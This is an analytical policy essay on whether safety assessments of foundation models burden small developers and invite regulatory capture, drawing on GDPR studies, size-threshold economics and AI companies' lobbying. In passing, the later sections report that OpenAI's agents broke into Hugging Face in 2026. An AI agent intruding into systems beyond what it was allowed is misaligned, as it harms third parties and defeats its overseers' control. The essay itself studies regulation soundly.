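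The principle has three parts. An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question. It is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would be at least as informative. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information. Mougan and colleagues would judge the burden relative to the provider's size and capacity, and also consider how the provider releases the model and how far it caused its own difficulties.

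Three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software differ in cost. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest. Testers plant a flaw and show the model the section of code that contains it. A real attacker would not get this help, so success is only a weak sign of danger, but a model that fails even with it is unlikely to manage a real attack. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, but testers have to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym covers more weaknesses, gives statistically stronger results, and appears to cost the most. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first and the others only if the result was worrying or inconclusive.

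Mougan and colleagues do not give prices for these tests, but a hypothetical example shows how much the order could matter. Suppose the three stages cost €20,000, €200,000 and €2 million per model. Of 100 models, 90 clearly fail the first stage and eight of the remaining ten fail the second, leaving two for the third. The total cost is €8 million, an average of €80,000 per model, whereas giving all 100 models the most expensive test would cost €200 million. A universal rule designed like this would be much less likely to drive small developers out of the market.

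The two models that reach the last stage still cost their developers €2.22 million each. If one of them belongs to a small firm, that firm is also the most likely to compete with the leaders, because its model is so capable. Proportionality allows the regulator to reduce the burden on a small firm. But a model that can break into a hospital's network is just as dangerous when its developer is small, and Mougan and colleagues give considerable weight to continuing the assessment until the evaluators have enough confidence in their estimate of the risk. Public money for the last stage would let evaluators test the firm's model as thoroughly as those of its larger rivals, while the firm paid less.

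### Apps and websites after the GDPR

No country has assessed foundation models for long enough to show how assessment affects the market. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers a partial comparison because it applies to firms of every size.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps entered fell by 47.2%. According to a University of Cambridge seminar summary of the study, the apps that left had very little usage.

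The apps that were never launched were a greater loss. In the study's model, developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed the fixed cost of developing it. The GDPR raised that cost and reduced revenue, partly by restricting targeted advertising, so developers launched fewer apps. They can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so they dropped some that would have been popular as well as failures. The number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run, the benefit consumers get from apps would be 32% lower.

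They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. 85% of them mentioned administrative burdens and 48% mentioned additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had developed an app but chosen not to launch it. The answers came only from developers still in business, so they may understate the effect.

An important limitation of the study is that unaffected apps were hard to find for comparison, because the GDPR applies to any firm that handles EU residents' personal data, wherever it is based. Some of the fall may therefore have had other causes.

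The result gives some support to the argument against assessing every foundation model, but the percentages do not carry over to foundation models. Many apps are cheap to make and earn almost nothing, so even a modest legal bill is a reason to abandon them, whereas someone who has spent millions on training a model has a much stronger reason to pay for an assessment. The GDPR also reduced revenue directly, with 38% of surveyed developers who relied on advertising reporting a decline, whereas an assessment would not usually stop a developer from charging for its model. The point about unpredictability applies better to foundation models, because nobody knows which small laboratory will develop the next leading model, and a rule that deters small laboratories will sometimes deter that one.

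Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied concentration more directly, among the outside vendors that websites use to show advertisements, count visitors and host videos. These vendors often handle personal data. Throughout 2018, the researchers visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and market concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

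By the end of the year, total vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, though concentration in advertising was still 6.3% higher than before. The recovery is hard to interpret because the industry had been growing for years and regulators had hardly begun to enforce the law. They issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. A peer-reviewed version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, later appeared in *Management Science*.

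This is a different route to entrenchment from the one Perault describes. Customers dropped the small vendors, possibly because a large vendor offered a better product or seemed less likely to get them into legal trouble. The cost of compliance did not necessarily bankrupt the small vendors. Something similar could happen with models if a firm building a screening tool picks a well-known supplier because its lawyers trust the paperwork. Exempting small developers from assessment would not prevent this and could make it worse, since they would have no assessment to show customers. A short, standard assessment that small developers could afford might help them.

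Johnson and colleagues also found that sites with few European users cut more vendors than sites with many. They suggest that this may be because the GDPR's maximum fine is a share of worldwide revenue. The AI Act's fines also depend on worldwide turnover, so a foreign developer with few European customers might decide that serving them is not worth the risk. Those customers would then have fewer suppliers, even if competition elsewhere was unaffected.

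### French employers and American banks

Studies of size thresholds are more relevant to revenue triggers. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusually large number of firms with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. From this pattern they estimated that the cost of the laws to firms above the threshold was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

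In the main estimate, the laws reduced welfare by the equivalent of 3.4% of GDP. Most of this loss occurred because wages could not fall enough to offset the extra cost. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3%. Workers lost the most and large firms lost a little. Small firms gained the most because they avoided the burden and could hire workers more cheaply.

So the French rule protected small firms and discouraged some of the better ones from growing, rather than entrenching the largest firms at the expense of the smallest. A revenue trigger for AI assessment would probably have effects in the same direction, but much weaker, because the French burden is largely a cost per worker, which keeps rising as the firm grows, while an assessment costs about the same whether the developer has 500 employees or 5,000. The economy-wide losses don't carry over to AI assessment at all,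 because they came from rules that applied to employers across the whole economy.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines how the same threshold affected innovation. The share of firms that innovated fell sharply just below 50 employees. Firms usually innovated more when demand rose in their export markets, but those just below the threshold responded much less. The paper estimates that the laws reduced innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

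The effect was limited to minor improvements. A firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway had reason to attempt something big enough to take it well past. A developer near a compute threshold might reason the same way and either stay below 10²⁵ FLOP or go far above it, leaving few models just over the threshold. Epoch AI's list to mid-2025 shows no obvious gap, with six models within 30% of the threshold. But its estimates are rough, and the list ends before the EU's duties began to apply.

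France may also be unusual. Aghion and colleagues note that such patterns are often hard to see at thresholds in other countries, and they attribute the clear French pattern to strict enforcement and strong unions. An AI Office with 40 people working on safety may have less influence on developers' plans, at least for now.

Companies may overstate what regulation costs them, as evidence from American banks suggests. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed additional rules on banks with assets above $10 billion, and more on those above $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, estimated the cost of these rules from the banks that kept their assets just below the thresholds. The profit a bank gives up by limiting its growth indicates roughly how much the rules would cost it. According to Columbia Business School, the costs that banks reported may have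 been significantly higher than those inferred from their behaviour.

The same method would be hard to apply to AI because only a few developers are near any threshold, while there are thousands of banks. But the warning about self-reported costs seems to apply well to AI. AI companies also gain from making regulation look expensive, whether they want an exemption or a weaker law. The Future Society had the opposite incentive, which is one reason to examine its choice of denominator so closely.

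### Developers who give the weights away

Some duties are impossible for open-weight developers to perform after release at any price, so exemptions based on cost do not solve this problem. The developer cannot recall or repair the copies, and it would learn of a serious incident only if somebody told it. Protecting the weights against theft makes sense only before release.

A law that required developers to be able to shut down every copy of their models would in effect ban open-weight release. No developer that releases its weights could comply, whether it is a university or a company with €20 billion in revenue. The law would still affect competition, because firms that build on open-weight models can run them on their own servers and do not depend on a single supplier's prices or terms. If firms lost that option, the companies that sell access to closed models would have more power over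 their customers.

Lawmakers need not exempt open-weight models from assessment. A workable rule would replace the duties that open release makes impossible with stronger testing beforehand, including tests of the model without its safeguards, and perhaps a staged release, in which selected users try the model before everyone can download it. Mougan and colleagues' approach allows for this because it considers how a provider releases its model. It is less clear whether they would regard the difficulties of an open release as the provider's own doing.

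Fixed costs are also a greater problem for a developer that gives its model away, because the model brings in no revenue to pay for a €2 million assessment. Some open-weight developers are large companies that can pay from their other businesses, but a university group or a nonprofit would need a grant. The AI Act's exemption for free and open models removes only some of the documentation work.

Another cost grows with the number of firms that build on a model. Meyers and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and assistance they will give. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If 300 firms built hiring tools on a free model, its developer might have to handle 300 requests for agreements from firms that had paid it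 nothing. Meyers and colleagues want the AI Office to clarify suppliers' responsibilities so that the rule does not deter suppliers from offering useful components. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell AI services, are among the organisations that supported their work.

### Computing power, data and distribution

Even if assessment makes it harder to compete, other obstacles may matter much more. Perault himself lists computing power, skilled staff and infrastructure among the daunting hurdles that start-ups already face. On The Future Society's figures, a developer needs about €234 million to build a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and another €1 million to comply with Article 28b, so abolishing the duty would reduce the cost of entry by less than half a per cent.

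The market was also concentrated before the duties existed. In December 2023, before the AI Act became law, The Future Society counted ten models from private companies above 10²⁴ FLOP, and six companies had made all of them. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI listed twelve developers with models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold ten times higher. The number of leading developers can evidently grow, but the EU's duties did not yet apply, so this does not show that it can grow under regulation.

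Large companies have other advantages that do not depend on the law. A firm that already runs a popular search engine or office program can offer its model to hundreds of millions of people without finding new customers. Those users' questions and corrections may help it improve the next version. Meyers and colleagues note that many developers now reach customers through cloud services and model platforms. A small developer may have to sell its model through a company that also sells a competing one.

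A small extra cost can be decisive only for a firm that is barely surviving. Investors who have agreed to put €234 million into a new laboratory are unlikely to withdraw over another €1 million. The cost argument is much stronger for the laboratory with an investment of €3.9 million, where compliance might cost 18% as much as the model itself. A universal assessment is most likely to stop that smaller laboratory rather than the near-frontier challenger.

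Delay could be more expensive than the assessment. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation would take between three and just over five months. A new laboratory that spends €1.5 million a month on wages and rent would lose €4.5 million if it had to wait three months before it could sell anything. A large company would have income from its older models in the meantime, though it might lose far more in sales. Much of the testing can take place during development, so the delay could be shorter than the evaluation. Still, a legislature might protect small developers more by setting a short deadline for any official review than by reducing a fee.

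### Small firms that buy models

The cost argument is usually about small firms that develop models. Many more small firms build products on other companies' models, and assessment can help them. The software firm with the screening tool pays nothing when the laboratory documents its model, unless the laboratory raises its prices. The firm also gets information that it would otherwise have to bargain for or try to find out by testing.

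Suppose a laboratory spends €30,000 on documentation that saves each software firm using its model €2,000 of testing. If 500 firms use the model, they save €1 million in total, and the saving matters most to the smallest firms, which have no testers of their own. If only three firms use it, they save €6,000, which is less than the documentation cost. A universal duty is therefore better value for popular models than for obscure ones, although standard forms could make it cheap for both.

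Small firms have advocates on both sides. The European Digital SME Alliance spoke in 2023 for firms that build applications, while Perault speaks for start-ups that want to train models and would rather avoid the duty of assessment. Both groups are small companies competing with much larger ones, so a legislator whose only aim is to help small business still has to choose between them. Requiring every provider to document its model, and only the largest developers to assess theirs, would give the application firms much of the information they need at a price most small model developers could afford.

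## Whether the largest developers can shape the rules to suit themselves

Suppose a law required every developer to pass a hacking test that cost only €1,000, a fee too small to drive anyone out of the market. If engineers from two leading laboratories had written the test around their own security software, a rival with equally safe but different software might still fail. The law would then favour the two laboratories, and lowering the fee would not help the rival.

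Critics usually call this regulatory capture. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) uses Carpenter and Moss's definition, in which a captured regulator serves the industry it should be regulating, or some other special interest, instead of the public.

### Capture, lobbying and agreement

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for regulatory capture. The policy must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry's influence on policymakers. A company that lobbies for an exemption and doesn't get it has therefore not achieved capture. If a legislator would have voted for the same rule without meeting the company's lobbyists, her vote may be a mistake, but the company did not cause it.

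Suppose a laboratory that already protects its model weights from theft asks for a law requiring developers to do so. The law would cost it nothing, but may still be a good one if theft is a real danger. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the law was worse for the public than some available alternative, and that legislators chose it because of the laboratory. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Carpenter's related warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not prove capture.

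People also disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve, the answers covered 14 goals, including preventing harm, innovation and legal certainty. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about preventing harm could disagree about whether the same exemption was capture.

Regulatory capture can make rules too strict or too weak. In the classic theory, from Stigler in 1971, established firms seek strict rules to keep rivals out. Most commentators on AI have this version in mind, according to Wei and colleagues, whose own definition also covers a company persuading the government to leave it alone. Only the classic version supports the claim that assessment entrenches the largest developers. If those developers mainly use their influence to weaken assessment, that is a reason to make the law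 harder to weaken.

### What the argument needs to show

The largest developers can easily get meetings with officials and know more about their models than officials do. The argument is that officials therefore rely on them to help write tests and standards, and end up with tests that match what those developers already do and that other developers can't pass.

There is good evidence that industry is well placed to influence AI rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. One of their interviewees said that high-level members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI that year with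 industry. These figures cover industry as a whole, not just the largest developers, and an industry lobbyist may work for a start-up or for a bank that uses AI.

A critic would need drafts, minutes or membership lists that trace particular clauses to companies to show that they wrote the tests. Comparing a test with the companies' practice before the law could show that it suits them, but even a close match might only mean that they had adopted a sensible practice early.

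Exclusion is the hardest part to prove. The critic would have to find a developer that was about as safe as the leaders but failed, or gave up, because of the test's design. Clear examples are hard to find, partly because binding assessments of foundation models are new.

### What seventeen interviews found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Interviewees mentioned six ways most often.

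| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering policymakers towards certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps | 9 |
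| Status | Relying on technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content and close relationships with journalists | 7 |

The numbers count the interviews in which a channel came up as important and don't measure how much it changed policy. Interviewees' examples of agenda-setting included voluntary safety policies, which can become the starting point for legislation, and companies' efforts to have governments regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models.

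Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted this was happening. One thought AI companies weren't trying to build barriers yet because they still had to turn their products into successful businesses. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

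Both reasons have weakened since. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A small firm may also be able to get close to the frontier for far less than a billion dollars.

A former congressional staffer came closest to describing the classic theory, suggesting that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

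Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, although many were worried about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues warn that their sample was small and not random. They also excluded current employees of the developers, who were the people most likely to know what the companies wanted but would have had reasons not to say.

Tran and colleagues looked for regulatory capture in public comments, which American agencies must consider before they issue a rule. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed regulations and requests for information about AI, then extracted the sources each comment cited. Business comments cited less technical evidence than other comments of the same length, though they should have cited more if companies were overwhelming officials with it. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more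 research and law.

This is evidence against only one channel of influence. A company that can get a private meeting has less need for footnotes, and citation counts do not measure influence. Tran and colleagues also describe Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, found much more. They searched 100 articles published around the final AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and counted 249 cases that fitted their patterns of capture. The most common patterns were promoting narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and breaking existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. Their definition is much broader than that of Wei and colleagues, since it includes acts such as breaking copyright law,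 which do not necessarily influence any policymaker. But the promotion of these narratives, like most of the interviews, points towards weaker rules.

### What companies asked for before the AI Act

Critics' best-known example is from May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licences. Because this required prior approval, a company that already had a licence would have had an advantage over one still waiting. But the proposal covered only the most powerful systems, so most small developers would not have needed a licence.

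In Europe, however, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of the model in ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. It made this argument in a White Paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, which Perrigo obtained for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that set out to use AI for high-risk purposes.

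OpenAI also wanted to update its systems for safety reasons without first waiting for a lengthy official assessment. It wanted certain uses in employment and education, such as drafting a job description, kept off the high-risk list.

The text the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 matched some of OpenAI's requests. It did not classify general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it left out an amendment on realistic AI-generated content that OpenAI had opposed. "They got what they asked for," an adviser at European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo. But the text also contained Article 28b, which would have required OpenAI to assess its models for risks. OpenAI said it supported treating foundation models as a separate category, but that does not mean it supported all the duties attached to that category.

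*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* presents the White Paper as a recent example of regulatory capture, but it is more clearly an example of lobbying. Showing capture would require evidence that the White Paper changed the text, which is plausible, and that the change was bad for the public, which depends on one's view of regulating models.

Another critic, from the digital rights group Access Now, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but opposed any proposal to make them the legal minimum. The complaint about inconsistency is fair, but OpenAI's opposition fits poorly with the classic theory of capture. A company trying to shut out rivals should want the law to require everyone to do what it already does.

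In October 2023, negotiators were considering stricter rules for very capable models and for general-purpose systems "at scale". In a paper that month, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google argued for dropping the second category. It said that neither training compute nor the number of users measures risk, since a system with few users can do great damage if those users make decisions in critical sectors. Google had an obvious interest in this, because a category for widely used systems would very probably have included its own.

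In its paper, Google compares two hypothetical models trained with the same compute. One developer checks its data for bias and tests its model repeatedly, while the other does neither. Google concluded that compute is a poor guide to safety. That is true, but the example is also a good reason to assess both models, since otherwise nobody outside the two companies would know which one had been tested.

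Google also warned that a compute threshold would miss unsafe smaller models, but it did not ask for binding assessments of every model, as a company trying to burden small rivals would. It wanted binding rules for general-purpose AI only where the AI was part of a high-risk application, plus a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. It resisted mandatory outside testing, citing trade secrets, unsettled methods and a shortage of qualified testers.

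If lawmakers insisted on an extra tier, Google wanted it to depend on how models performed in tests. Voluntary codes or similar forums would settle the details, including which models the tier covered. Industry was to collaborate on the code, so companies could have helped decide whether the rules applied to them. This fits the worry about who writes the tests, but it would probably have led to lighter rules for Google rather than heavier ones for its rivals.

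The trade association CCIA came closer to the classic theory. Project DisCo's *AI Act*, a post on CCIA's blog from the same period, attacks "asymmetrical regulation", meaning strict rules for the largest AI companies and much lighter ones for the rest. CCIA wanted rules to apply to every developer according to risk. It argued that a small model can do at least as much harm as a large one, and that leading companies already face constant scrutiny from regulators, journalists and the public.

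Scrutiny is a weak substitute for assessment, because journalists can't test a model before its release. CCIA did not want heavy duties for everyone. In its post, it complained that the AI Act's requirements were already too burdensome. It later supported a higher compute threshold, which would also have exempted more developers.

### What companies have asked for since

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, while Mistral, a much smaller developer, signed it. Both decisions would be strange if the Code were mainly a barrier protecting the largest companies. The simplest explanation for signing is that it makes compliance easier to demonstrate.

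OpenAI changed its position on California's SB 53 within about a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025, warning Governor Newsom in a public letter that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law by making developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements.

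Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these requirements could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer companies, but that they might also be necessary. The requirements would hinder start-ups only if California applied them to start-ups, and SB 53's main duties apply only to large frontier developers. If the new requirements were limited in the same way, the competitors facing higher costs would be other large companies.

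That could still help OpenAI, which said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law would make its largest rivals bear similar costs, which is close to what the former congressional staffer described. The public might benefit too, since a laboratory is less likely to maintain expensive safeguards if its rivals can save money by going without them.

OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on its behalf for mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities, including common tests and independent assessment. Lehane wanted the rules to cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and to exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers nowhere near it.

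He also endorsed four California bills, two of which concern AI assessors. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration, independence, transparency and accountability requirements for AI auditors. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four, and attributed the change to the recent jump in models' capabilities.

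The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* is more suspicious. It argues that leading laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would need to build a department to comply. This argument overlooks the exemption OpenAI asked for, but it would still apply to a company approaching the frontier for the first time. The article also notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is using his own money, not the company's, to back a political fund that campaigns against state AI rules.

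The omissions from the federal framework OpenAI published in June 2026 may matter more than its requests. The government's evaluator could not block a model's release under the framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In 2023, Altman had proposed an agency that could take a licence away.

### Whether these requests fit the theory

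If large companies wanted assessment mainly as a barrier against small rivals, they should favour duties for every developer and oppose exemptions based on size.

| Request | Does it fit? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's White Paper, 2022 | No. It sought fewer duties for model developers | Lower costs |
| Altman's call for licensing, 2023 | Partly. A licence could delay a challenger, but most small developers would not need one | Sincere concern, or good publicity |
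| Google's paper, 2023 | Half. It opposed size tiers but did not want binding duties for every model | Lower costs, and reasonable doubts about compute |
| CCIA's post, 2023 | Mostly. It wanted one set of rules for all | Its members would have carried the burden of a large-firm rule |
| OpenAI's opposition to SB 53, 2025 | No. It opposed a law whose main duties fell on large firms | Lower costs |
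| OpenAI's call for national rules, 2026 | No on who is covered, possibly on what they must do | The summer's incidents, investors' confidence, or sincere concern |
| OpenAI's support for SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | Unclear. It depends on who qualifies as an assessor | A need for results that outsiders will believe |

Only CCIA's post fits well, and even CCIA wanted lighter requirements. A simpler explanation for most of the earlier requests is that companies prefer rules that cost them less. This is consistent with *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which claims that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers in recent decades, though it adds that large firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

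OpenAI's requests in 2026 are harder to explain by cost. The company had just let its agents break into another firm, so it had reason to look responsible before selling shares. Its executives may also have been alarmed. Outsiders have no reliable way to separate these motives.

Public requests are an imperfect test of what large companies want, because a leading laboratory may not care about small developers at all. Suppose five laboratories are at the frontier and help to write the assessments. The firm that threatens them is the sixth, which will soon be large enough for the law to apply. The five could support an exemption for every start-up in the country and still benefit from an assessment that the sixth would find needlessly hard. Their public requests therefore count against the idea that large companies want universal assessment to drive out small rivals, but are much weaker evidence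 of whether they would shape the details of a rule for large developers in their own favour.

Companies' public requests are also an incomplete record of what they want. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. If so, the risk of weak rules is greater than the public record suggests.

### When smaller firms win the exemption

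Small developers lobby too, and a size exemption is an obvious request for them to make. The Future of Life Institute presumed that France, Germany and Italy were protecting Mistral AI and the German developer Aleph Alpha, but it inferred this from who would benefit. The evidence about Mistral is more direct, as two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the company and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it.

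Mistral's lobbying would count as capture if it produced an exemption that harmed the public, whatever the company's size. The three governments' proposal would also have spared OpenAI and Google from binding duties, so a campaign fronted by European start-ups could have given the largest American companies what they wanted. CCIA, by contrast, cited the same start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, as evidence that Europe had a thriving industry and did not need special rules for the biggest firms.

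Legislators can reduce this risk by asking for a reason for each threshold that would still hold if no company had lobbied for it. A revenue threshold passes this test because assessment has a fixed cost, which small developers are less able to afford. Raising a compute threshold just enough to exempt a favoured domestic company fails the test, unless there is evidence that models of that size are safe.

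Groups outside the AI industry could also capture a regulator. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while California was considering SB 1047, imagines an agency that supervises frontier models but finds few catastrophic risks. When parents begin teaching their children at home with AI, teachers' unions press legislators to respond. The agency needs a budget and regulates the models involved, so it starts to question the developers' safety paperwork.

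The story is speculative, but it gives a good reason for the law to limit what such an agency may examine. One commenter objected that having no agency could be worse, because politicians would then write a broader law in the panic after a scandal.

### Safeguards and who might capture them

The most direct protection is for someone other than the developers to set the tests. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funded from outside industry. An office that can write and run its own tests has less need to accept a company's. The EU's AI Office is short of staff for this, and the Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

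The people who know how to test advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them, or may hope to. Longer waiting periods before officials can join a developer would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but would also deter some good candidates. Recruiting from universities would not easily avoid the problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for a large technology company or received money from one. It is therefore hard to assemble a panel with no industry ties, although such ties don't make the academics' research wrong.

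Taking part in private standards bodies requires a lot of staff time. If a standard takes two years of weekly one-day meetings, each participant gives up about 100 working days. A large developer can send four people, while a charity with six staff may be unable to send anyone. The resulting standard can then suit the large developer even if nobody acts improperly. Public money for participants from small firms and civil society would help, though broader participation can slow the work down.

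If a regulator tests whether an outsider can steal a model's weights, rather than requiring a particular security product, each developer can choose its own protection. The rival in the opening example would pass such a test. But someone still has to decide how skilled the outsider should be, and a developer could influence that decision as well.

Outside auditors can check whether a developer did what it claims, and rules like those in AB 1405 are meant to keep them independent. That is difficult in a market with few clients. If only five developers need audits and one firm audits them all for equal fees, losing one client costs the firm a fifth of its income. A ban on tying the firm's fee to the audit's result, as in Illinois, doesn't remove the fear of losing the client the next year. The regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, but then a developer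 with influence over the regulator would also have influence over its auditor.

Even a well-paid auditor may come to think like its clients. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that AI auditors attend the same policy and standards events as the companies. Wei and colleagues compare this to the financial industry before the 2008 crisis, when such closeness was common. Changing the auditor every few years might help, if there are enough qualified firms.

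An evaluator's powers also affect how much a company gains by influencing it. A company can ignore an evaluator that can only publish its findings, so it has less reason to lobby. If the evaluator can stop a release worth billions, its decisions matter more to the public, and the company also gains far more by swaying them. A legislature that grants this power therefore needs to set stricter rules on the evaluator's funding, appointments and contacts with industry than it would for an evaluator that only publishes reports.

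Capture would be easier to detect if a public record showed who proposed each requirement in a test and what evidence they gave. A rival developer that failed the test could then see who had asked for the requirement that excluded it and whether that requirement had a safety reason. The record would start before the first draft, the stage at which one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought industry could have the most influence. It would be more useful than publishing lobbyists' meetings, which another interviewee thought would help only slightly.
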